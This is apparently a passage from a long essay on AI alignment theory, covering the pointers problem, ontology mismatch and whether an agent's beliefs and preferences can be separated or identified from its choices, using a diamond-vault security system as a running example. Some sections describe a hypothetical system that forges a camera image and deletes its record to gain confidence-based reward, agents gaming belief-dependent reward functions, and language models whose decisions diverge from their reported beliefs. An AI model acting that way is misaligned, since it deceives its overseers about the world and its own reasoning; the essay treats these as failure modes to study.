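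Demski also asks why the people who want help should accept a translation. They can't follow the AI's model, but they can watch what the AI does, study its design and form beliefs about its reliability. His test is whether, under their own model, the AI's estimates of depression correlate robustly with the truth. Correlation with their own estimates would be the wrong test, because the AI could pass it by fooling them.

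People can trust someone else's judgement of a latent variable more than their own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has just won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. Suppose a patient thinks his own judgement of whether he has recovered is right 90% of the time and hers is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. He starts with even odds, then judges that he has recovered, but she judges that he hasn't. By his own beliefs, the odds that he has recovered are 0.9 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. He should defer to her, even if her theory has no single variable for depression.

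Demski therefore proposes that an AI should maximise people's values using models that, in those people's own judgment, track what they care about. This handles both the mismatch in ontology and people's limited ability to evaluate options, since each calls for a model that is better by standards they accept. However, if depression isn't a single hidden fact, there may be no true value for the psychiatrist's estimate to match. Demski accepts this, and says that people must decide for themselves what would count as a more accurate model. People can also be wrong about whom to trust, and a persuasive fraud would pass the same test as the psychiatrist. Demski adds that an AI might not need to track depression at all, if people can see that its policy will do good.

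### When morality depends on ghosts

Demski strengthens the ghost example in stages. He first imagines a society where nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains the importance of honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. Learning that there are no ghosts would be a shock, but an AI could handle this if people's beliefs already included how they would respond to the discovery, since it could learn that response along with everything else.

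In the final version, people know how they would probably react but don't trust that reaction. They might keep their values and drop the explanations. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts, leaving only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to choose, and calls this the essence of ontology mismatch.

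Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubts that the example is worrying. He thinks of a person's values as many separate influences on their decisions, only a few of which would use a variable for ghosts. If that variable turned out to refer to nothing, the other influences would remain, and people would still protect their families. Turner accepts that one could invent a mind whose values mostly depend on a variable that learning will remove, but he isn't particularly concerned about them.

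This is a good answer to the ghosts, because most people's reasons for loving their children don't depend on a single belief. It works less well for depression, where evidence replaces the variable with several others instead of setting it to "false". In a comment on Wentworth's original post, Demski raised the broader worry that almost nothing people value is a basic part of reality, so an AI could predict the world accurately with very different concepts. A reader replied that someone can want more tables even if tables aren't a basic part of reality. On this view, the AI should learn people's concepts, adjust them in ways people would endorse, and use the result. Demski agreed, but said many people he had argued with wanted an AI to use its own, better concepts.

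### Learning the prior along with the utility function

Demski thinks an AI should take on a person's prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) as well as their utility function. He argues that an agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, so it has no reason to want a helper that combines its utility function with someone else's beliefs. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, the person can't trust its plans, however well it knows their values.

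Suppose the vault's owner has the beliefs and utilities of the first example. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being inside, so her expected utility is 9 for staying quiet and 7.7 for raising the alarm. An AI with the same utilities but a probability of 0.5 would calculate 5 for staying quiet and 6.5 for raising the alarm, so it would raise the alarm. By the owner's beliefs, that choice has an expected utility 1.3 lower than staying quiet.

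Whether she should object depends on why the AI disagrees. Perhaps it has seen a broken window, which she would agree is nine times as likely if the diamond is gone as if it is still there. Updating her own 0.9 on that evidence also gives 0.5, so an AI with her prior would raise the alarm too. But if the AI reached 0.5 only because it started from different assumptions, she has no reason to accept the result. Demski concludes that using the person's prior has no downside, because if she would trust the AI's model after seeing the evidence for it, an AI with her prior would too.

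Many readers disliked an earlier version of this idea because real human beliefs are often badly wrong. Demski replies that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their behaviour or brains. This prior would include their views on how to revise a concept such as "ghost" when it fails. This makes the proposal more attractive but complicates the distinction between belief and preference, because an AI learning such a prior would have to learn how people want to reason as well as what they believe.

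Vanessa Kosoy, who has proposed a model in which more detailed hypotheses all map back to one fixed ontology, agrees that the AI should use the person's prior, but asks how an AI with the same prior could do better if the person already acts almost optimally by it. Kosoy answers that the AI can observe and do different things from the person. For example, it might have a programmable computer, which would let it consider hypotheses that the person can't.

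Demski's argument made sense to Wentworth and moved him towards the view that solving the pointers problem would mean working out when a person defers to an AI's model, and how to translate between the AI's variables and the person's. But he disagreed with the suggestion that there is probably no general way to find correspondences between models. He expected a method that works for most concepts and "throws an error" for ghosts, reporting a failure instead of returning a wrong match. He accepted that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

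He pursues this hope in later research, and Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between agents who make the same predictions. Wentworth's annual research update, *The Plan* (2025), calls these results a major foothold but says more work remains. One commenter on the update objects that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like human ones. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) makes the related complaint that the theory's usual examples are gases, dogs and trees, and rarely friendship or goodness. A survey of alignment research, *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (2026), still counts the pointers problem as open. It treats the question of who or what a person's values apply to as a separate problem, and finds little research on it. A translation that works for diamonds would be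 enough for the vault, but most of what people care about is harder to describe.

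## What it means for belief and preference to be separable

Demski's proposal that an AI should learn a person's prior along with their utility function assumes that the two can be told apart. Being separable could mean that belief and preference are separate in how an agent is built, in what its choices reveal, or in how its beliefs lead to its actions. They can be separable in one of these senses but not in another.

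### Architecture, behaviour and causation

An agent is separable in the architectural sense if a designer can replace either its world model or its utility function without changing what the other means. The vault's owner should be able to install a better world model and have the old utility function still give 10 when the diamond is inside. She should also be able to install a utility function for rubies without changing what the system expects burglars to do. An agent may allow only one of these replacements. For example, changing Dreamer 4's task at run time does not change its forecasts, but there is no reason to expect a reward head trained on one network's vectors to work on another's.

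An agent's beliefs and preferences are behaviourally separable if its choices alone determine exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale. *Subjective Causality* (2024) represents preferences over actions with a causal model, a probability distribution over background conditions and a utility function over complete outcomes. But if two such representations predict the same choices, we can't tell from those choices which one describes the agent. Even simple bets can suggest different probabilities when they are paid in dollars than when they are paid in yen, if the exchange rate depends on which state is true.

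An observer therefore has to limit what the utility function may depend on. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let it depend on the action and the true state, but not on the agent's observations. Otherwise, one could explain any behaviour without attributing any beliefs to the agent, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever it does after each observation and 0 to everything else. The limit is partly a convention. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observer could distinguish beliefs about the state from preferences that happen to track the state through the agent's observations, and they count both as belief.

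With this limit, they can test whether a language model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. Suppose a model reports the same probability of disease for two groups of patients, but more often treats the group that turns out to be ill. Its decisions then reflect information missing from its reports. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in four medical settings, although they were small for the strongest models.

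The causal sense of separability sets the strictest condition on how beliefs lead to actions. An agent meets it if its beliefs affect its actions only through the outcomes they lead it to predict and the value of those outcomes.

### The arrow from belief to utility

A causal influence diagram of the vault makes the causal sense of separability precise. A solid arrow runs from the diamond's present location to the camera image, and another from the image to the system's belief state. A dotted information link connects the belief state to the action. Solid arrows run from the action and the present location to the diamond's later location, and from there to utility, so the belief state can affect utility only through the action.

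The action also affects the next camera image, and through it the system's later belief state. Adding a solid arrow from that belief state to utility breaks causal separability, because the system can then gain utility by changing what it will believe, whatever happens to the diamond. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intentions, like incentives, require a directed path from a decision through the variable concerned to utility. If the system has no decisions left to make, the extra arrow is the only path from its later belief to utility, so without that arrow it can't intend to end up believing that the diamond is safe.

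Everitt and colleagues draw an arrow from belief to reward in their analysis of Hibbard's approach, because the reward function takes the belief state as its input. They warn that an agent may game such a function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Any program that computes a utility defined over latent variables has the same dependence on belief, so whether belief and preference are separable depends largely on what the function does with the belief state.

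Causal separability can also fail between belief and action, if something other than predicted value determines what the agent does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a measure of this. Suppose the vault system gives a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being inside but raises the alarm anyway. The belief-action gap is the 1.3 of expected utility that it loses by raising the alarm instead of staying quiet. The value of perfect information, which a perfect camera would provide, is another 0.5, so the total expected loss is 1.8.

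Okcu and colleagues applied this measure to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs with probes, simple classifiers trained to read variables from a network's internal activity, and inferred the value of each position from the model's moves. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. After reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with its estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs were less certain.

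However, this is weak evidence about the model's preferences. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The researchers also fitted a separate value function at each stage, so some of the change in the gap may come from the inferred values.

### Expected utility versus a reward for certainty

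A latent-defined utility can use the belief state in a way that keeps the two factors apart. If b(z) is the probability that the agent gives to state z, and u(z) is the utility of that state, the agent's expected utility is

U(b) = Σ b(z) × u(z)

This is linear in b because each state has a fixed utility and the belief state supplies only the weights. An arbitrary function R(b) need not have this form. It could reward confidence, doubt, or a probability of exactly 0.37, regardless of the vault's actual state.

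Let b now stand for the probability that the diamond is inside. With utilities of 10 for "inside" and 0 for "gone", expected utility is 10b. Compare this with

R(b) = 10 × (b² + (1 − b)²)

| Probability that the diamond is inside | Expected utility, U(b) | Reward for certainty, R(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.2 |

The two functions look much alike at beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, so a designer who tested only those might not notice the difference. But a system that maximises R values being nearly sure of a theft as much as being nearly sure that the diamond is safe. In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) describe a surveillance robot with this kind of goal, which has no preference between states "so long as it knows what that state is". They conclude that no reward defined on states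 and sensor choices alone could express the goal.

Suppose the alarm is disconnected, so the system can't act on anything it learns, and the system can take one look through a perfect camera. If it starts with a belief of 0.5 that the diamond is inside, it has an even chance of becoming certain that the diamond is inside and an even chance of becoming certain that it is gone. R is 10 either way, so looking raises the expected value of R from 5 to 10. If the system starts with a belief of 0.9, looking raises it from 8.2 to 10. Looking doesn't change expected utility, which stays at 5 for a starting belief of 0.5 and at 9 for a starting belief of 0.9.

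The general reason is that when an agent updates by Bayes's rule, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals its present belief. A linear function of belief therefore has the same average before and after the evidence. A convex function, whose graph curves upwards like that of R, has a higher average afterwards if the evidence can move the belief, so the agent gains from certainty itself. A concave function has a lower average afterwards, which gives the agent a reason to avoid finding out.

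Convexity alone doesn't show that an agent values certainty for its own sake. As *Convex Is Back* (2025) explains, each action's expected reward is linear in the belief, but the value of acting optimally is convex. With the alarm reconnected, the system can stay quiet for 10b or raise the alarm for 3b + 5, whichever is higher. Perfect information improves that choice, and is worth 1 at a belief of 0.5 and half as much at 0.9.

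A suitable decision problem can reproduce any convex reward for certainty. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) prove in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that every concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty equals the expected utility lost by not knowing the state in some decision problem. For R, the problem is to report a probability and receive a payment that depends on how close the report was to the truth. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to the diamond being inside does best to report 0.9. It then receives 9.8 if the diamond is inside and −6.2 if it is gone, for an expected payment of 8.2, which equals R at that belief.

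Satsangi and colleagues use the same idea to make their robot easier to program. They replace a curved reward with several straight lines that touch it, then turn each line into a guess the robot can make about the state. In their two-state example, a right guess earns −0.35 and a wrong one −1.21. The best guess has an expected reward of about −0.44 when the robot gives one state a probability of 0.9, and −0.78 when it gives each state 0.5, so greater certainty still brings a higher expected reward. They prove that the straight-line and guessing versions have the same value for corresponding policies.

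That proof assumes that the robot's beliefs always follow Bayes's rule. Suppose the vault system could forge a camera image, delete its record of having done so, and become certain that the diamond is inside. R would rise from 8.2 to 10. But if the system were rewarded for the accuracy of its report, it would expect forging the image to yield 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, an average of 8, so it would leave the camera alone. The two objectives lead to the same choices when the evidence is honest, but they can lead to different ones when the system is able to deceive itself.

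### Three tests

These differences suggest three tests for an agent whose design is known or whose choices an experimenter can control:

- Swap the beliefs. Give the agent a different belief state and compare the values it assigns to complete outcomes, including what it will know at the end. The differences between those values should stay the same.
- Add evidence while holding the outcome fixed. Offer the agent an observation that can't affect the vault or any later decision. An agent that cares only about the diamond shouldn't pay for it. The experimenter can repeat the offer with a forgery that the agent knows it will later believe.
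- Relabel the states. Exchange the names of the states throughout the world model, so that every prediction stays the same, but leave the evaluation function alone. The score for the same situation shouldn't change.

An agent fails the swap test if its utility for each outcome is the logarithm of the probability it currently assigns to that outcome, because its values change with its beliefs. The agents in the next table all keep their values when their beliefs change, but they differ on the other tests.

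| What the agent values | Pays for useless evidence | Pays for a forgery | Keeps its score when states are relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond being inside | No | No | No |
| Reducing its uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being confident that the diamond is inside | No | Yes | No |
| Having an accurate belief | Yes | No | Yes |

The first agent, the ordinary security system, gives a different score when the order of the states is reversed, because its program treats the first number in the belief state as the probability of "inside". The reversed encoding described by Everitt and colleagues would make it prefer an empty vault. Its preferences are separate from its beliefs in the causal sense but not in the architectural sense. Reversing the order doesn't affect an agent that values certainty, since R(b) is the same whichever state comes first.

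### Curiosity, reassurance and knowledge

Curiosity rewards give an agent reward for reducing its uncertainty. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) studies agents that maximise the sum of an ordinary reward and a second term, ρ(b), that depends on the belief state. In this version, ρ is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A perfect look into the vault reduces entropy by 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when the agent's belief is 0.5, and by 0.33 nats when it is 0.9.

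Such an agent earns more when it starts out ignorant, but this need not make it fail the swap. If the diamond stays where it is and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rewards for successive looks add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. The starting entropy is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent does fail the swap when it can buy useless evidence.

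The weight a curious agent gives to information expresses a preference, even when a theory fixes that weight. Cooper and Velasquez argue that curiosity needs no tuning because the theory of active inference sets the weight at 1. But if the owner multiplied every reward and penalty by ten, the curious agent would care a tenth as much about information relative to everything else, while an ordinary expected utility maximiser would choose exactly as before. In one of their test environments, where the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the agent gathers more information than is worthwhile. Designers may accept this for practical reasons, since *Math for AI safety* describes valuing information directly as a substitute that takes less computation than the planning that would reveal what the information is good for.

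Wanting to be reassured is a different preference. Suppose the vault system's score is ten times the probability it will later give to the diamond being inside. It expects to gain nothing from an honest look, but it would favor the forged photograph that did nothing for the diamond's owner. The ordinary security system uses the same formula, but it judges a plan by its present belief about where the diamond will be, while this system judges a plan by its forecast of its own later belief. The linear formula therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent cares about the world.

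Eliaz and Schotter, in *Paying for Confidence*, found that people facing a risky decision would pay to learn how likely their choice was to be the best one, even though the answer wouldn't change their choice. They attribute this to a desire to raise one's confidence by ruling out bad news. People who follow Bayes's rule can't expect news to raise their confidence on average, so they wouldn't pay if the value of confidence rose in proportion to probability. Either some levels of confidence are worth disproportionately more, or people expect better news than they should.

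Someone who values knowledge rather than certainty wants her beliefs to match the facts. She will pay to look into the vault but refuse the forgery, because she knows it might leave her confidently wrong. The tests distinguish her from both the curious agent and the reassurance seeker, although all three care about their own beliefs.

### Legitimate preferences about one's own beliefs

It would be odd to call all such preferences defective. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein trace the idea that people derive pleasure and pain directly from their beliefs to Jeremy Bentham, whose list of pleasures included those of memory, imagination and a good reputation. Economists later treated beliefs only as inputs to decisions. Molnar and Loewenstein consider this a long diversion, and they describe recent work on "belief-based utility" as a return to the older view.

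There is experimental evidence that people will accept pain for information they can't use. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed 40 participants a series of coin flips with two possible prizes. Participants could accept painful heat on the forearm to find out which side paid which prize, and so how much they had won. They received their winnings either way. They accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials, and were more willing when the prizes differed more. By the evidence test, these people weren't maximising money alone.

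A person's beliefs and preferences can be separable even if she values knowing the truth, because her future knowledge can be one of the outcomes to which she assigns utility. Suppose the owner of a vault values her diamond being safe inside at 10 and, separately, values knowing the truth at 1. If she now gives a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being inside, not looking is worth 9 to her and looking is worth 9 + 1 = 10. If she gives it 0.5, the figures are 5 and 6. Her present belief supplies the probabilities, but the value of knowing stays at 1 when that belief changes. In a diagram of her decision, an arrow from her later belief to utility therefore represents a real preference. It would be a mistake only if she cared about nothing but the diamond.

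This answer could make separability too easy, because one can rewrite any R(b) as a utility function over outcomes that include the agent's later belief. Yamin and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they stopped utility from depending on observations. Anyone who counts beliefs as outcomes has to say beforehand which features of those beliefs matter, and keep those features fixed when testing the agent. An agent whose utilities are logarithms of its present probabilities still fails the test, because it has no fixed values to specify beforehand.

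A legitimate preference about beliefs can also have bad effects. Molnar and Loewenstein note that changing a belief can be much easier than changing reality. They describe a model by Akerlof and Dickens in which workers in a dangerous industry choose to believe that accidents are unlikely, which spares them anxiety but leads them to forgo safety measures. A person may decide that peace of mind is worth some extra risk. The vault's owner has no reason to give her security system the same preference, and she can reward it for accurate beliefs about the diamond's location instead of confident ones.

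## What choices reveal about beliefs and preferences

An owner who knows how her security system works can replace its beliefs or relabel its states and see what happens. Suppose another owner bought the same system second-hand, without a manual, and can only watch when it raises the alarm. She can't determine from its choices what probability it assigns to a theft or how much disutility it assigns to one, even if it is perfectly rational and she sees every choice it could make.

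### The same choices from different beliefs

Let p(s) be the probability that an agent gives to state s, and U(x, s) the utility it assigns to receiving prize x in that state. Because U takes the state as an input, the worth of a prize can vary with the state, which makes the utility function state-dependent. Now pick any other probability distribution q that is positive wherever p is, and define a new utility function:

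V(x, s) = p(s) × U(x, s) / q(s)

An act f yields the prize f(s) in state s. Its expected utility under q and V is

Σ q(s) × V(f(s), s) = Σ p(s) × U(f(s), s)

because q(s) cancels in every term. Both pairs give every act the same expected utility, so they predict the same choices. Here are two systems that their owner could not tell apart:

| | Confident system: diamond inside | Confident system: diamond gone | Doubtful system: diamond inside | Doubtful system: diamond gone |
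|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of staying quiet | 10 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Utility of raising the alarm | 8 | 5 | 14.4 | 1 |

Staying quiet is worth 9 to both systems, and raising the alarm is worth 7.7. The confident system assigns a low probability to a theft but gains 5 by raising the alarm after one, while the doubtful system assigns even odds to a theft but gains only 1.

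Watching the systems learn doesn't help. Suppose a window breaks, and both systems assign that a probability of 0.9 after a theft and 0.1 otherwise. The confident system's probability that the diamond is inside falls to 0.5, and the doubtful system's falls to 0.1. The confident system now compares 5 for staying quiet with 6.5 for the alarm, and the doubtful system compares 1.8 with 2.34, so both raise the alarm. But before the window broke, the confident system would have given it a 0.18 probability of breaking, and the doubtful system 0.5.

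Economists call this the identification problem. According to Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, they originally assumed it away. If an agent's choices can be explained by a pair of probabilities and utilities that gives each prize the same utility in every state, they treat those probabilities as the agent's beliefs. But finding such a pair doesn't show that it is the right one. Leonard Savage, whose axioms became the standard foundation for subjective probability, called the problem serious in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, but said he would put up with it until someone found a better approach.

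### Dollars and yen

Assuming that utility is state-independent can also give more than one answer about a person's beliefs, because the answer depends on which prizes are treated as the same in different states. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) shows this with an example in which the states are three possible exchange rates, with a dollar buying 100, 125 or 150 yen.

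A bookmaker sells three tickets, one for each of these rates. Each ticket pays $1 if its rate occurs and nothing otherwise. A customer values the tickets equally. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, she must assign each rate a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the bookmaker now sells tickets that pay 100 yen. That is worth $1 at the first rate, $0.80 at the second and about $0.67 at the third, so the customer values the new tickets in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.67. If a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, her probabilities are in the same ratio. Dividing each number by their total gives probabilities of 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

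The customer's bets in both currencies come from one consistent set of preferences, and a state-independent utility function in either currency fits them all. But a dollar and a fixed number of yen can't both keep the same worth when the exchange rate moves. Savage's axioms give a unique probability only after we decide which prizes have constant worth, and her bets don't settle that. Pricing the tickets in loaves of bread wouldn't settle it either, because we would still need to know whether a loaf is worth the same to her at every exchange rate.

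Savage met a similar puzzle in what he called small worlds. These are the simplified problems people use to make decisions because nobody can think about the entire world, and their outcomes leave out further uncertainty. He found that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give different probabilities from the larger world it simplified. Savage attributed this to the way the small world was constructed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue that it is another case of the currency problem, because different things count as constant prizes in the two worlds. If they are right, two observers who describe an agent's outcomes differently may infer different beliefs from the same behaviour.

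### The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

Savage's theory needs outcomes whose value doesn't depend on any further belief. One of his examples was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these are.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without final outcomes, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it axioms. In this theory, probabilities and utilities both belong to propositions, such as "the alarm sounds" or "the diamond is gone". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

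U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Bolker assumes that every proposition can be divided further in this way. He then proves that P and U represent the same preferences as P′ and U′ if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

P′ = P × (cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

The numbers must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps better propositions ranked above worse ones.
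- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- cU(A) + d > 0 for every possible proposition A, which keeps the new probabilities positive.

If c is 0, then d must be 1, and the formulas change only the zero and unit of utility. If c is not 0, they also move some of the agent's preference into its probabilities. Writers on agent foundations call this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. When each proposition is plotted with P on the horizontal axis and P × U on the vertical axis, the permitted changes include rotations.

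Suppose the security system assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the diamond being inside and to its being gone, with utilities of 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. Let a = c = d = 1 and b = 0. The new probabilities are 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The new utilities are 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 and −0.5 / 0.5 = −1. The certain proposition has a utility of 0 both before and after, so it still ranks between the other two.

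The effect on a decision is easier to see after dividing each proposition according to what the system does:

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, diamond inside | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Alarm, diamond inside | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Alarm, diamond gone | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.15 | −0.67 |
| Quiet, diamond gone | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

Under the original numbers, staying quiet has a utility of 0.1 and raising the alarm has a utility of −0.1. Under the new ones, the utilities are about 0.09 and −0.11. The system therefore prefers to stay quiet in both cases, but its apparent beliefs have become strange because its action now carries information about the diamond. Under P, the probability that the diamond is inside is 0.5 whichever action the system takes. Under P′, it is 0.82 if the system stays quiet and 0.67 if it raises the alarm.

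An obvious objection is that raising an alarm can't affect whether a thief has already come. Critics of Jeffrey's theory similarly complain that it confuses evidence with causes. Broome replies that this is a weakness in a theory of decision but not in a theory of valuation, which ranks propositions by how good it would be for them to be true. In any case, someone who rejects P′ because the system understands causes is using knowledge of the system's beliefs that the ranking alone doesn't supply.

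Savage avoids the rotation by requiring his agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, even impossible ones, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's agent only has to compare propositions given what it believes about the world. Bolker and Jeffrey think this difference is why their theory determines probability less precisely. Demski sees the framework as a reason to let agents value propositions directly, without a utility function, but dropping the utility function doesn't remove the ambiguity.

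The one exception is when some propositions are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. Then any value of c other than 0 makes some probability negative, so the agent's preferences determine its probabilities. In the example above, a proposition with a utility of −2 would get a negative probability. But a utility function confined to a fixed range never meets this condition, and Broome notes that it isn't clear what feature of someone's preferences would make their utilities unbounded in both directions.

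### Simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Scientists usually prefer a simple explanation when many fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, show why simplicity isn't enough to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function, which encodes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's mistakes, and therefore its false beliefs.

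Suppose the security system raises the alarm whenever it rains. A sensible explanation might be that it wants to protect the diamond and overestimates how many thieves work in the rain. But there are other explanations that fit perfectly:

- The system is fully rational, and its reward function gives it a point for doing exactly what it does.
- The system wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
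- The system is perfectly anti-rational. It always does the worst thing by its own lights, and its reward function penalises exactly what it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the correct explanation's planner on its reward function gives the system's behaviour, and a short, fixed piece of extra code turns that behaviour into any of the three explanations above. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly more complex than the correct explanation, and that limit doesn't depend on the system's behaviour.

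The proof allows the correct explanation to be the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that it will usually be more complex, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of behaviour can replace them. Assuming full rationality would exclude the anti-rational system, but wouldn't distinguish the confident system from the doubtful one, since both are rational.

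### Questions about imaginary probabilities

An observer could also ask people what they would choose if the states had stipulated probabilities, as Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) proposed. Suppose the owner asks her security system what it would do if the probability of a theft were one half. A confident system would say that it would raise the alarm, because that has an expected utility of 6.5, compared with 5 for staying quiet. A doubtful system already believes that the probability is one half, and it would stay quiet, because that has an expected utility of 9, compared with 7.7 for the alarm.

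The method can also recover the actual probabilities. To the confident system, choosing the right action is worth 2 if the diamond is inside and 5 if it is gone. With enough bets, the owner can find the ratio of these stakes weighted by the system's beliefs, which is 0.9 × 2 to 0.1 × 5, or 3.6 to 1. At stipulated even odds, the ratio is 2 to 5, or 0.4 to 1. Dividing 3.6 by 0.4 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is inside.

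This works only if the agent answers accurately and its utilities stay the same when it imagines different probabilities. The method is most useful when no prize could plausibly be constant across states. According to *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997), assuming the same possible consequences in every state makes no sense when there is a risk of death or serious injury. The paper also uses hypothetical probabilities, and even hypothetical choices of those probabilities. In Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's version, an imaginary experiment determines both the state and the prize.

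Tsakas wants to avoid hypothetical choices, which he considers cumbersome. His example is a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives his recovery a probability of 0.9. But she might value money much more if he recovers and they can spend it together.

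To separate the two, Tsakas introduces a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy. The husband enters a drug trial in which he has a known 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs in the ordinary way. Suppose they show that she would give a probability of 0.8 to his having received the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he doesn't. If x is her overall probability that he recovers, then

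0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

so x is 0.25. That figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. The probability that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1. This is the belief she would have had without the trial, and it is far from the 0.9 that the insurance suggested. It also means that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

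The equation works because the chance of getting the drug is known independently of her beliefs about his recovery. The confident and doubtful systems disagreed about the same kind of quantity, the overall probability that the window would break. Anyone who knew that both systems accepted the correct figure could have used that figure to tell them apart.

Tsakas proves that a proxy identifies the agent's beliefs if it meets four conditions. The agent must have no stake in the proxy once the state is known, some result of the proxy must leave the original belief unchanged, the agent must accept the proxy's known probabilities, and the proxy must be sufficiently correlated with the state. Traditional choice data can test the last condition if the first is true, but can't confirm the other three. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible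 assumption with one they can defend. The wife's indifference to a placebo is easy to defend because we know a lot about what people want. A similar assumption would be harder to defend for an unfamiliar AI system, whose preferences are what the observer is trying to discover.

### Are beliefs real or constructed?

So far, I have treated the confident and doubtful systems as different, but philosophers disagree about whether they differ at all.

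Constructivists think preferences come first, and probabilities are only a way of describing patterns in them. On their view, the two systems have the same preferences, so the owner is asking about a difference that doesn't exist. Realists think credences, or degrees of belief, are psychological facts that exist independently of preferences and help cause them.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a form of realism that doesn't take the numbers too literally. The philosopher Lyle Zynda had shown that replacing each probability p with 9p + 1 still predicts the same choices if the rule for combining credences with utilities also changes. The new rule multiplies each utility by its new credence, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. In the vault example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 9.1 and 1.9. Staying quiet scores (9.1 × 10 − 10) + (1.9 × 0 − 0) = 81, and raising the alarm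 scores (9.1 × 8 − 8) + (1.9 × 5 − 5) = 69.3. Both scores are nine times the original expected utilities.

According to the draft, this is only a change of notation, like measuring length on a different scale. The structure that matters is that credences and utilities are independent factors, and any credence function can be combined with any utility function. Zynda's version preserves this structure, but the change from p and U to q and V doesn't, because it multiplies utilities by 1.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, and these multipliers depend on the original beliefs. On the draft's account, the confident and doubtful systems are therefore different minds that happen to make the same choices.

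The independence this argument relies on is close to architectural separability, and it gives realism practical consequences. If an engineer could write a probability of 0.5 into the confident system's belief state, that system would start raising the alarm, while the doubtful system, which already holds that belief, would stay quiet. Even if realism is true, though, the engineer would still have to find the belief state, and a trained network may not have one that she can change without also changing its utilities.

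### Recovering a world model from known goals

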